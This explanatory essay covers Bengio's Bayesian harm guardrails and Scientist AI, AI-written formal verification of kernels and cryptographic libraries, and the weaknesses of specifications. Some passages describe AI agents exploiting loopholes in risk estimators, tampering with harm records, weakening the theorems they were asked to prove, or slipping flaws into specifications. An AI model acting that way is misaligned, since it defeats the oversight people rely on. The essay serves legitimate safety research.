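The guardrail can therefore exclude theories with a very low posterior. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory τ* is always among those kept. The highest probability of harm under any kept theory is then an upper bound on the true probability, for every action at every time. A smaller α makes the guarantee more certain, but it also makes the guardrail take less probable theories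 into account.

### An example with three theories

Suppose an AI that manages a power grid proposes to send extra current through an old line on a hot day. The line may be sound, it may be worn, or it may have a damaged joint, and each theory has a prior of one third. The readings from the line so far had a probability of 45 percent if it is sound, 3.5 percent if it is worn and 1.5 percent if a joint is damaged. Bayes' rule then gives these posteriors:

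| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the line fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Worn | 7% | 1% | 0.07% |
| Damaged joint | 3% | 30% | 0.90% |

A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 2 percent chance of failure would allow this one, because the average risk across the theories, weighted by each theory's probability, is 1.06 percent. If the joint is damaged, however, the true risk is about 28 times that average.

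The rule for independent data picks the theory with the largest product, which is the theory that the joint is damaged. Under that theory, the chance of failure is 30 percent, far above the threshold, so the guardrail blocks the action.

Under the rule for dependent data, the result depends on α. If α is 0.01, the damaged joint stays on the list because its posterior of 3 percent is more than 1 percent of the total. The guardrail again blocks the action, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 97 percent. If α is 0.05, the damaged joint drops off the list. The highest remaining chance of failure is 1 percent, so the guardrail allows the action, but the guarantee holds with probability at least 85 percent rather than 97.

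On these figures, there is a 90 percent chance that the line is sound and the cautious rule has blocked a nearly harmless action. If an inspection changed the posteriors to 97, 2.9 and 0.1 percent, all of these rules would allow the action. Such evidence has to come from somewhere other than the blocked action.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a "bandit", a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a player chooses among levers with unknown payouts. Their bandit has ten levers, each labelled with a list of ten digits, all 0 or 1, that the AI can see. A lever's average payout is the number of positions where its label and a hidden list of the same kind both have a 1, and each pull adds random noise. Each of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible hidden lists is a theory, and all the theories start with the same prior.

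The bandit explodes if a single payout exceeds a limit, which the researchers set to the average payout of the best lever in a typical game. The most profitable levers are therefore also the most dangerous, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety. A game ends after an explosion, after 25 pulls, or when the guardrail rejects every lever.

The researchers ran 10,000 games for different thresholds and compared four guardrails. One averaged over the theories, two used the cautious rules, and one used the true list, which was hidden from the others.

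With α close to 0, the rule for dependent data rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions but also little reward, even when the threshold was loose. The rule for independent data was about as conservative, although its assumptions do not hold in this game. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Reward rose with the extra risk up to a point, but at a threshold of 10 percent, games began to end so early that reward fell again. For intermediate values of α, the cautious rule did about as well as averaging, but in some settings it led to both more explosions and less reward.

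The formal guarantee applies only when α is close to zero, the most cautious setting. Because the true list has a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, and a 95 percent guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. In practice, the guardrail overestimated the danger more often than the theorem requires. But when α was large, it usually underestimated the danger of levers with a 50 percent chance of exploding, which were the most important ones to catch.

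### Small risks add up

With a threshold of 10 percent, even the cheating guardrail let the bandit explode in many games. Bengio and colleagues explain in a footnote that if every pull has a 10 percent chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 percent. The (1 − ε)^n formula for errors in a world model uses the same arithmetic.

To keep the total risk below 1 percent over 25 actions, the threshold for each action would have to be about 0.04 percent. Over a million actions, it would have to be one in 100 million. Thresholds this low can stop an AI from doing anything. In the power line example, the chance of failure is 0.1 percent even if the line is sound, so a threshold of 0.04 percent would block the action whichever theory is true.

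The chance δ that the guardrail drops the true theory covers the whole run, however long it lasts. Only the risk that the guardrail is designed to allow grows with each action. The paper's six open problems do not include how to divide a total risk among many actions.

### Scientist AI

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that develops AI meant to be safe by design. It has since received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Its main project is Scientist AI, which Bengio and others proposed in 2025 as an alternative to AI agents. A Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. It could help with research and serve as a guardrail for untrusted agents. In an overview, LawZero describes agency as combining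 intelligence, goals and the means to act. The project aims to increase only the intelligence.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed safety case centred on a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is true. Its training data separate facts from claims. A flat-Earth web page, for example, is recorded as a claim that a certain society made, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The aim is for people to learn what is probably true rather than what a human would probably say.

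Training moves the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior and never rewards it for what happens after people act on its answers. The hope is that this gives it no incentive to manipulate anyone. A separate program, called the scaffold, takes any actions. Before acting or releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much this would raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and holds back if the increase is too large. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold that is about to install a software patch could go ahead, ask a human for approval or choose a safer option, depending on the predicted risks.

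This guardrail is less conservative than the one from 2024. The Predictor approximates the posterior probability of harm, which averages over theories, while the earlier guarantee used the plausible theory that gave the highest probability of harm. For the power line, a perfect Predictor would estimate the risk at 1.06 percent, even though the true risk might be 30 percent. In the new safety case, safety is therefore relative to the posterior, not to the true theory. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers.

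Their main theorem addresses a different danger, which is that training might accidentally produce a Predictor that systematically hides harm:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define R_shell, they group randomly initialised Predictors by their distance from the posterior and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. They argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, which a random Predictor is very unlikely to make. They argue that C_bad is small because training does not reward such underestimates. These arguments are plausible but not proofs, and the theorem's bound is only as reliable as the values assumed for R_shell and C_bad.

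Much of the design also remains to be built. The safety case gives requirements for the process that separates facts from claims, but not a finished method. According to the safety case, it would also be hard for people to confirm from a Predictor's behaviour that its training met the main condition. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. Honest mistakes are a large omission for a guardrail, since a Predictor with no hidden goals can still fail to foresee a disaster.

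### Is the true theory among the candidates?

Both of the 2024 bounds require the true theory to be on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on an online forum, argues that this makes the guarantee circular. To confirm that the list contains a theory that is right about every relevant harm, people would have to show that the AI's world model is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve.

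Bengio and colleagues themselves show that the posterior can fail to converge. Suppose the AI considers only two theories about a coin, that it lands heads 70 percent of the time or that it does so 30 percent of the time, but the coin is actually fair. However many times the coin is flipped, the AI will at some later point be almost certain of one theory, and later still almost certain of the other.

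They also point out that with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the candidate theories closest to the truth. This gives some reassurance about everyday predictions, but a theory can predict ordinary observations very well and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster. The critique is therefore right that the bound on harm no longer holds.

The list of theories in the 2026 safety case includes every causal model that people could write down, at any length, in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, which should cover all known science. This makes it much more believable that the list contains the true theory, but it would have a serious drawback under the cautious rule of 2024, because the prior favours short theories exponentially. If each extra bit of length halves the prior, a true theory 1,000 bits long starts with a prior of about 10^−301, and α has to be smaller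 still. The guardrail would then have to take account of a rival theory that predicted harm until the evidence against it was overwhelming. Some rivals might agree with the true theory about everything observed so far and differ only about the proposed action, in which case no existing evidence could rule them out.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio suggests looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people cautiously consider what could go wrong without describing the whole world. Such bounds might hold even if no single theory is completely right, but nobody has yet derived them.

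The method therefore deals with only part of Knightian uncertainty. It protects against giving too little weight to a theory on the list, but it still needs a prior for every theory, and it does not protect against a danger that all of them omit.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

In the bandit game, harm is an explosion. For real decisions, Bengio and colleagues want people to describe harm in ordinary language and the AI to keep several interpretations, each with a probability. If people forbid "serious damage to the environment", the AI would not have to commit to one definition of "serious". A cautious guardrail could block an action that is harmful under even one plausible interpretation. This is a sensible way to handle ambiguity, but it makes overcaution worse, and the AI still needs data that are informative about harm. The paper leaves the source of these data to future work.

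Records of harm can also mislead. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when somebody records it. No data can distinguish the two as long as the records are accurate. An AI that relied on the second theory could conclude that tampering with the records is harmless. With a small enough α, the guardrail would very probably keep both theories until the records first become inaccurate. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could therefore block the first attempt to tamper.

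People also disagree about values. The 2026 safety case covers statements that are definitely true or false, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise that a Scientist AI would converge on moral truth. Such an AI might accurately predict how many people a dam would displace, but someone would still have to decide whether that harm is acceptable.

### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over all theories of the world. Bengio proposes training neural networks to estimate it, and argues that more computing power would make the estimates more accurate without any new data. Safety would then improve as AI becomes more powerful, the opposite of what most accounts of AI catastrophe describe.

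In the meantime, the guardrail can leave a margin for error. If the estimates are within 0.3 percentage points of the exact posterior and the limit is 1 percent, it can block every action with an estimated risk above 0.7 percent. However, the 2026 safety case assumes only that large errors become rare among the questions people actually ask. An AI agent that searches for profitable actions may find these rare errors. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues listed as an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. The 2026 safety case does not cover adversarial questions.

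*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) presents a related dilemma. Its theorems imply that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. But if the Scientist AI is just as powerful, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI at all. People might want both because a Scientist AI only makes predictions, so something else has to propose plans. But that does not explain how a weaker guardrail could reliably check a stronger agent.

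A proof checker avoids this dilemma because it can be far less capable than the AI that wrote the proof. The Bayesian guardrail's risk estimate has no certificate that a small program could check, so the neural network that produces the estimate is part of the trusted base. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would instead write safety proofs for ordinary software to check. This would remove the need to trust a neural network's reasoning, but the proofs would still depend on an accurate world model.

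## Verified software, written by experts and by AI

Verifying software requires only a small world model, and experts have verified programs by hand for decades. Their record is a baseline for judging what AI can do.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved as much as possible out of the kernel, leaving 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which spells out individual processor instructions. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

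The proof has three layers. The top layer is an abstract specification, which describes what each request to the kernel should do but not how. The middle layer is a more detailed version that specifies the algorithms and data structures, and the bottom layer is the C code. The team proved that the detailed version does only what the abstract specification allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed version allows. The C code therefore does only what the abstract specification allows. The proof covers any behavior by other programs, including malicious behavior. If its assumptions hold, the kernel can never crash or get stuck in an endless loop, and no malformed request can subvert it.

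Klein and colleagues assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the kernel's handling of the processor's caches were correct. They also left out the 1,200 lines that start the kernel, which leaves 7,500 lines of verified C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The group later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the binary code the processor runs correctly implements the C, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

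Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. About nine of those 20 went into general tools and research, and 11 into the seL4 proof itself. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 23 for each line of C. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar proof for another kernel would take six person-years. One new feature affected less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on.

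Verifying the C code also exposed 144 defects, beyond the 16 that student projects and an adaptation to another type of processor had already revealed. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. Klein and colleagues grant that a cynic could say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third as long as the C code when both are in the same notation, and that its concepts are easier to reason about.

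### Verified software under attack

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested verified software against professional attackers in its HACMS programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two people. At each stage, a red team had six weeks to break in, with full access to the source code and design documents.

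Before the rebuilding, the red team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and could take over the quadcopter in flight. Sixteen months later the researchers handed back a quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of new high-assurance code, and the red team could not break in.

In the next, harder test, the vehicles ran seL4, which separated the software needed for flight from an ordinary, unverified Linux system that handled a camera. The researchers gave the red team complete control of the Linux system. In six weeks, the red team could neither break out of it nor disrupt either vehicle. During one flight, the red team wrecked the quadcopter's camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

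The researchers had proved that the quadcopter's software could not misuse memory, would ignore any message that was malformed or came from someone without credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message it received. They had not proved most of this code fully correct, but these limited properties, together with the separation that seL4 enforces, were enough to stop a skilled team.

The trial excluded attackers with physical access and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Nobody broke in during the six weeks, but that doesn't show that a break-in was impossible.

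The shortage of experts was a bigger obstacle. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 specialists in formal methods. They also advise against verifying existing programs, because writing a program and its proof together is easier.

### The vericoding benchmark

Vericoding, in which an AI writes both the program and the proof, follows that advice without needing a specialist for each proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could do it.

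Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The researchers built them from older verification benchmarks, programming puzzles and the documentation of mathematical libraries. If a source included a program or a proof, they deleted it and left a gap for the AI being tested to fill. If it had only an informal description, they used AI to write a formal specification. Language models also translated specifications between languages, and a model checked each translation against the original.

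Nine models attempted the tasks that passed quality checks. On most tasks a model had five tries, and it saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The researchers' scripts rejected known ways of cheating, such as Lean's "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, and did not let the models alter the specification. The headline results count a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it:

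| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The Lean figures leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications, which the researchers scored separately.

Many of the tasks appear in all three languages, so differences between the languages account for much of the gaps in scores. Dafny passes most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, and the AI only has to add hints, such as what remains true each time a loop repeats. Verus also uses a solver, but its programs use the limited-size numbers of a real computer, so the AI must also prove that no calculation overflows. That requirement would have exposed the binary-search bug that went unnoticed for two decades. A Dafny proof about unlimited whole numbers would not have exposed it, so part of Dafny's higher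 score comes from easier theorems. Verus is also newer, and models have been trained on less of it.

In Lean, the AI has to write much more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models did badly there mainly because they had learned Lean from mathematics rather than from programs. The test also showed the models what remained to be proved only five times per task, while a person writing Lean sees this after every step.

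### Results in 2026

A year later, AI agents could solve nearly all the problems in several benchmarks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a set of Rust verification problems, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar per proof. VeriContest's creators had found that the main bottleneck for the best models was writing proofs.

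*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that another system, EasyProver, settled all 189 tasks in Verina. The nine models tested on the vericoding benchmark, which included the same tasks, had together solved 25 percent of them in Lean. The two scores are not directly comparable because EasyProver also got credit for proving a statement false.

Scores also depend on which proofs the researchers accept. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of the 100 verification tasks under the benchmark's own rules. One setup's score fell from 100 to 89 when the researchers excluded proofs that relied on axioms they did not allow.

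Whole projects are still harder than single programs. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can write all the code and proofs for 43 projects based on real software, each with many interdependent parts. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. *Vero* attributes the failures to the difficulty of organising a large project, not to a lack of skill at individual proofs.

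AI has also verified software that people rely on. SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library in Windows, and Microsoft is gradually moving it from C to Rust. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of its Rust code, some of it deployed and some experimental. The Lean code totals 237,000 lines, including about 125,000 lines of proofs written by AI agents. They estimate that verification costs a few dollars per line of Rust, which suggests a total of tens of thousands of dollars.

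The work became much faster. Early on, the team needed about six months to verify one layer of a single algorithm. By the end, an agent could formalise, write and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, and people then spent a few days reviewing the result. Ho and colleagues don't estimate how much of this gain came from AI, because they were also improving their other tools.

### An operating system verified in 102 days

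The closest AI-written counterpart to the seL4 proof is a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified its 6,657 lines of C and assembly in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, and Claude wrote the proofs. Unlike seL4, xv6 was not designed to be easy to verify.

The proof covers the exact bytes the processor runs, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The processor model comes from RISC-V International, the body that maintains the RISC-V processor standard. The proof also covers the start-up code, several processor cores working at once, and power cuts at any moment. The 2009 proof of seL4 relied on the compiler being correct, left out the start-up code, and covered only one core.

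The effort took two researchers 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of rented servers. The result is 1.6 million lines, of which Claude wrote nearly 1.3 million and other programs generated the rest. The work required a lot of human direction. The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, totalling about 160,000 words. Half were 13 words or shorter, and many were just requests for the proof of a particular function. In the longer ones, the researchers chose the abstractions for the proof or rejected ones that Claude had proposed.

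The main theorem limits what can appear on the screen when a user types certain commands. If the user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem does not require any output, so a computer with a permanently blank screen would satisfy it. The researchers ruled this out by running the system and watching it respond. seL4's guarantee is stronger in this respect, because its proof shows that every request to the kernel finishes.

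The proof exposed 11 bugs in xv6. One had escaped notice because people had tested the kernel only on an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware. The emulator starts with a certain memory feature switched on, but under the official standard the feature starts switched off, which xv6 could not handle. The researchers found another bug while specifying the command that ends a process. When told to end process zero, which doesn't exist, the kernel marked an unused slot, and the next process to take that slot died immediately. This broke none of the kernel's internal safety rules, but the researchers noticed it because an accurate specification of the command would have looked so strange.

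The researchers adapted the proof to 26 revised versions of xv6, and a typical update took 35 minutes of AI time and two prompts. Most of these revisions did little more than move code to new addresses, so they are not comparable with the seL4 feature that took a person-year. But even the longest update, for a revision that added a new check to the kernel, took only about 12 hours.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) compares human and AI work more directly. Its author had spent several months proving part of a compiler correct by hand. With Claude Opus 4.6, a comparable proof of 7,800 lines took about 96 hours. This is one person's experience, and having done the earlier proof may have helped with the later one.

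### When the specification is wrong

Once proofs are cheap, the specification becomes the weak point.

In the worst case, a specification is vacuous, meaning that every program satisfies it. This can happen by accident, for instance if the specification constrains a program's behavior only on inputs that can never occur.

More often a specification is incomplete. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives the exact theorem about the AI-written version of zlib. The theorem covers compressing and recovering any data smaller than about a gigabyte. It does not cover files produced by anything other than the library's own compressor, and an attacker would send such files. On its own, the theorem also doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original.

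A complete specification can also differ from what the user meant. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appears more than once. An AI could write a program for either reading and prove it correct.

A successful check can therefore mean very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) points out that a verifier may accept a proof whose conclusion never refers to the specification it was meant to establish. An automatic search can catch this, but a specification that is too weak is harder to catch. *Verified but Vacuous* tests for this weakness by checking that the specification accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones, though such tests miss any requirement that nobody thought to include.

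In one of several studies of how common these errors are, Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions from their benchmark. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations of the originals. So in roughly a quarter of the successes, the AI had proved something other than what the researchers intended.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit of CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 tasks that includes turning written descriptions into specifications. AI agents found faults in 80 of the reference answers, about half. An AI would have received credit for matching any of these faulty answers. The agents also found four tasks that were impossible to solve as written. CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings and agreed with all of them.

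AI can write fairly good specifications for small problems. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), the LeetProof system wrote specifications for 188 Verina tasks from English descriptions. Of these, 150 were logically equivalent to the reference versions, and 169, or 90 percent, were correct or defensible. Most of the others were stricter than necessary, and three were wrong. Random testing caught errors in two specifications that an AI judge had approved, which is a good reason not to rely on AI review alone.

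An error rate of a few percent may be tolerable for programming exercises, but a large system can have hundreds of specifications, and a single faulty one may be enough to let an attacker in.

### From what people mean to what they specify

Lahiri argues that translating people's intentions into specifications deserves as much research as proving programs correct. Only the user knows what the user wants, so Lahiri suggests judging a specification by examples that people can confirm. The specification is "sound" on those examples if it accepts every correct output, and its "completeness" is the share of altered, incorrect outputs that it rejects.

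If a program sorts the list [3, 1, 3], the correct output is [1, 3, 3], and two altered outputs might be [3, 1, 3] and [1, 3]. A specification that requires only that the items be in order accepts the correct output, so it is sound on this example. It rejects [3, 1, 3] but accepts [1, 3], so its completeness is 50 percent. The quality of this measure depends on the altered outputs, which should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

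Another approach is to ask the user only questions that help choose between possible programs. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. If the task is to find the items that two lists share, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, that rules out every program that keeps repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they correctly judged to be right or wrong rose from 40 to 84 percent. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the gain is large for the effort of answering a few questions.

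Sometimes people have already written down what they want in detail. For example, published standards describe the format of internet messages. The 3DGen system uses AI to translate these standards into a specialised formal language. A verified tool then generates the code that reads the messages, so nobody has to write a separate program. 3DGen has produced such code for 20 formats.

Most software has no such standard. Lahiri acknowledges that nearly all the results so far concern small, self-contained functions, and that it is unclear what a specification for a machine-learning system should look like. Programmers also spend most of their time changing existing software, where the specification has to define what should change and what should stay the same.

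### Where the bugs were

Several groups have searched for bugs in verified software, including CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof that the code it produces behaves like the original program. The computer scientist John Regehr's tool Csmith, which tests compilers on random programs, had found 325 bugs in C compilers by 2011. Fisher and colleagues report that it found bugs in CompCert too, but only in the model of the hardware and in an early stage of the compiler that the proof did not cover. After about six processor-years of testing, CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find errors that produced wrong code.

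A later review, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), reached the same conclusion and found no problems in the verified parts. The bugs were in the specification and in code that people had trusted without verifying, and many were ordinary mistakes that systematic testing could catch.

*Verifying Verified Code* (2021) examined software that engineers had verified with an automatic tool called CBMC, and found serious bugs in the specifications, one of which may have been there for years. To save effort, the engineers had also replaced some functions with simplified stand-ins during verification. A faulty stand-in for the function that deletes a table entry had hidden another specification error. The engineers had checked which lines of code the verification reached, but this did not reliably reveal the errors.

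The bugs that kirancodes found in the AI-written zlib were also outside the proofs. *who watches the watchers* explains that kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on code it knew to be verified, and then had Claude attack six parts of the library overnight.

For xv6, many of the errors were in the model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on an emulator and two other implementations of the processor, and found 35 differences from their model. For example, their model of the disk always carried out requests in order, but the emulator's disk sometimes reorders them. Until they corrected this, their proof applied only to a disk that never reorders requests. They also found a bug in the official processor model.

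None of these searches found a verified program that violated a theorem whose assumptions held, which is good evidence that the proofs are reliable. But an AI that wanted to insert a flaw could put it in the specifications or hardware models, where human experts already make mistakes.

### What AI changed

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) | SymCrypt (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs by | Experts | AI, with experts directing | Mostly AI, with experts reviewing |
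| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 16,700 lines of Rust |
| Formal text | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines | 237,000 lines |
| Human effort | About 20 person-years | Two researchers for 102 days | Not measured |
| AI cost | None | Under $3,000 | A few dollars per line of code |
| Main things trusted | Compiler, assembly code, hardware | Models of the processor, memory and devices | Compiler, translation into Lean, hardware |

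Even if both xv6 researchers worked every day, they spent about seven person-months, roughly 1/35 of the seL4 team's effort. AI explains only part of the difference, since they also had 17 more years of research and better tools to draw on. The $3,000 also excludes the time of two experts who knew which proof to ask for. Still, far more organisations could pay for this than for 20 years of specialist work.

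The amount that people have to read has fallen much less. To know what the xv6 theorem about screen output means, someone has to check 4,627 lines of definitions and trust about 21,000 more in the processor model. The kernel itself has only 6,657 lines. seL4's abstract specification was about as long as the xv6 definitions, at 4,900 lines. About 3,000 of the 4,627 lines for xv6 describe the computer's memory and devices, so other projects could reuse them. The remaining 1,600 or so define what xv6 in particular is supposed to do, and a reviewer has to understand them.

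Ho and colleagues make such reviews easier by keeping each specification as close as possible to the published standard, so that people can compare the two line by line. They also run each specification on official test cases. People still have to read the main theorems carefully, because the AI models sometimes add unsound assumptions or weaken the statements they are supposed to prove.

This kind of review works well for cryptography, where experts have agreed on exact standards. For most other software, someone has to write the specification first. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* reports a perfect score by a team that also verifies software for customers. The team does not yet know how well that result will carry over to its customer work.

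## Cryptographic code: human experts, random search and a verified checker

Encryption relies on arithmetic that must be correct and very fast. Experts have usually written the code for it by hand, but ordinary compilers can also generate it, and an automated search can now produce it with a proof of correctness. All three kinds of code do the same job, so researchers can compare their speed on the same processors.

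Browsers mostly set up secure connections with elliptic-curve cryptography, which does arithmetic on whole numbers of about 256 bits and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed large prime. The Curve25519 scheme uses the prime 2^255 − 19, and the P-256 scheme uses a different one. An ordinary processor handles 64 bits at a time, so a program splits each large number into pieces called limbs, multiplies the pieces and carries from one to the next, much as people do with decimal digits.

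Division is slow, so programs avoid it by using the form of the prime. For example, 97 is 100 − 3, so every 100 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97, and 1,234 has the same remainder as 34 + 12 × 3 = 70. For the prime 2^255 − 19, the program multiplies the part of the number above the lowest 255 bits by 19 and adds it to the rest.

### Why experts wrote the code by hand

A mistake in this arithmetic can let an attacker in, even if it affects very few inputs. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2019) lists 26 bugs in cryptographic code, marks two of the carrying errors as exploitable, and notes that such bugs occur even in code that respected experts have written and audited. One bug in the OpenSSL library had at most about a one in 54 million chance of showing up in a random test, yet other researchers built a practical attack on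 it. In another library, the mistake was a single wrong variable name in 16,184 lines of repetitive handwritten code. According to slides by Erbsen and colleagues, comments in OpenSSL's code for P-256 incorrectly stated that certain values could not overflow, and the first attempt to fix this was also wrong.

Experts kept writing the code by hand because compilers produced code that was too slow. Compilers speed up programs mostly by improving loops and branches, but this code has almost none. It avoids branches that depend on secret data, because the time they take could reveal the secret. The code is mostly a long sequence of additions and multiplications, whose speed depends on their order and on which values stay in the processor's few registers. Experts made these choices in assembly language and had to repeat the work for each prime and type of processor.

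### Fiat Cryptography

Erbsen and colleagues built Fiat Cryptography, a compiler that generates this arithmetic and a proof that it is correct. They wrote each algorithm once, in a short general form, and proved it correct with the proof assistant Coq.

The compiler then adapts the algorithm to a particular prime and processor. The general program for addition, for instance, works through two lists of limbs of any length. When each number has three limbs, the compiler reduces this program to three additions. It also calculates the largest possible value of each intermediate result and chooses a word size that can hold it. Two inputs of up to 2^31 can add up to 2^32, which is just too big for a 32-bit word, so the compiler assigns 64 bits. The proofs cover these steps for every prime, so nobody has to write a new one for each prime. Erbsen and colleagues generated code for 80 primes.

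Google adopted the code for Curve25519 and P-256 in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library that its Chrome browser uses. By 2019, about half of the secure connections that browsers opened worldwide relied on this code. *Fiat Cryptography*, a later set of slides, gives the share as probably over 95 percent.

For Curve25519, the generated code was almost as fast as the best handwritten assembly. On one Intel processor, the main operation took 152,195 cycles, compared with 151,586 for the assembly. Without an extra algebraic shortcut, the generated code took 174,637 cycles. BoringSSL's developers eventually dropped their expert assembly for this scheme. The generated code was easier to combine with lookup tables, which made some operations more than twice as fast.

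For P-256, the generated code was much slower than the best assembly, taking at least 1,143 cycles to add two points on the curve, compared with about 550. Fiat Cryptography produced C code, which an ordinary compiler then translated into machine code. The P-256 code uses all 64 bits of each limb, so it must constantly track carries, and the compilers moved these carries around needlessly. When compiled with GCC, the same code took 1,828 cycles.

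The compilers also weakened the guarantee. One version of GCC translated the verified P-256 program into code that gave wrong answers, and a version of Clang crashed while compiling it. BoringSSL kept the handwritten P-256 assembly as an option for servers where speed is critical and operators can install patches quickly.

### How CryptOpt searches for faster code

CryptOpt (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the C compiler with a simple form of evolutionary search. It starts from Fiat Cryptography's list of operations and writes a correct assembly program by randomly choosing an instruction for each operation and an order that computes each value before it is used.

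CryptOpt then makes one small change, either moving an operation to another permitted place or replacing an instruction with an equivalent one. In a small example from the paper, two such changes shorten a program from 17 instructions to 11. The processor stores the carry from an addition in a single bit, which the next addition can overwrite. The original program performed an unrelated addition before the one that needed the carry, so it had to copy the carry elsewhere and fetch it back later. One change moved the addition that needed the carry ahead of the unrelated one, which made the copying unnecessary. The other replaced an instruction that needed a preparatory step with one that did not.

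After each change, CryptOpt runs the old and new programs many times on the real processor, in random order, and compares their median times. It keeps the new version unless that version is slower. Because CryptOpt measures speed directly, it doesn't need a model of the processor's timing, which can depend on undocumented details.

Each search begins with 20 random programs and tries 1,000 changes to each. It then continues with the fastest program for another 180,000 changes. Kuepper and colleagues ran three searches on each machine for each of 18 functions (multiplication and squaring with nine primes) and kept the best of the three results. Searching and checking took between 20 and 40 hours per machine.

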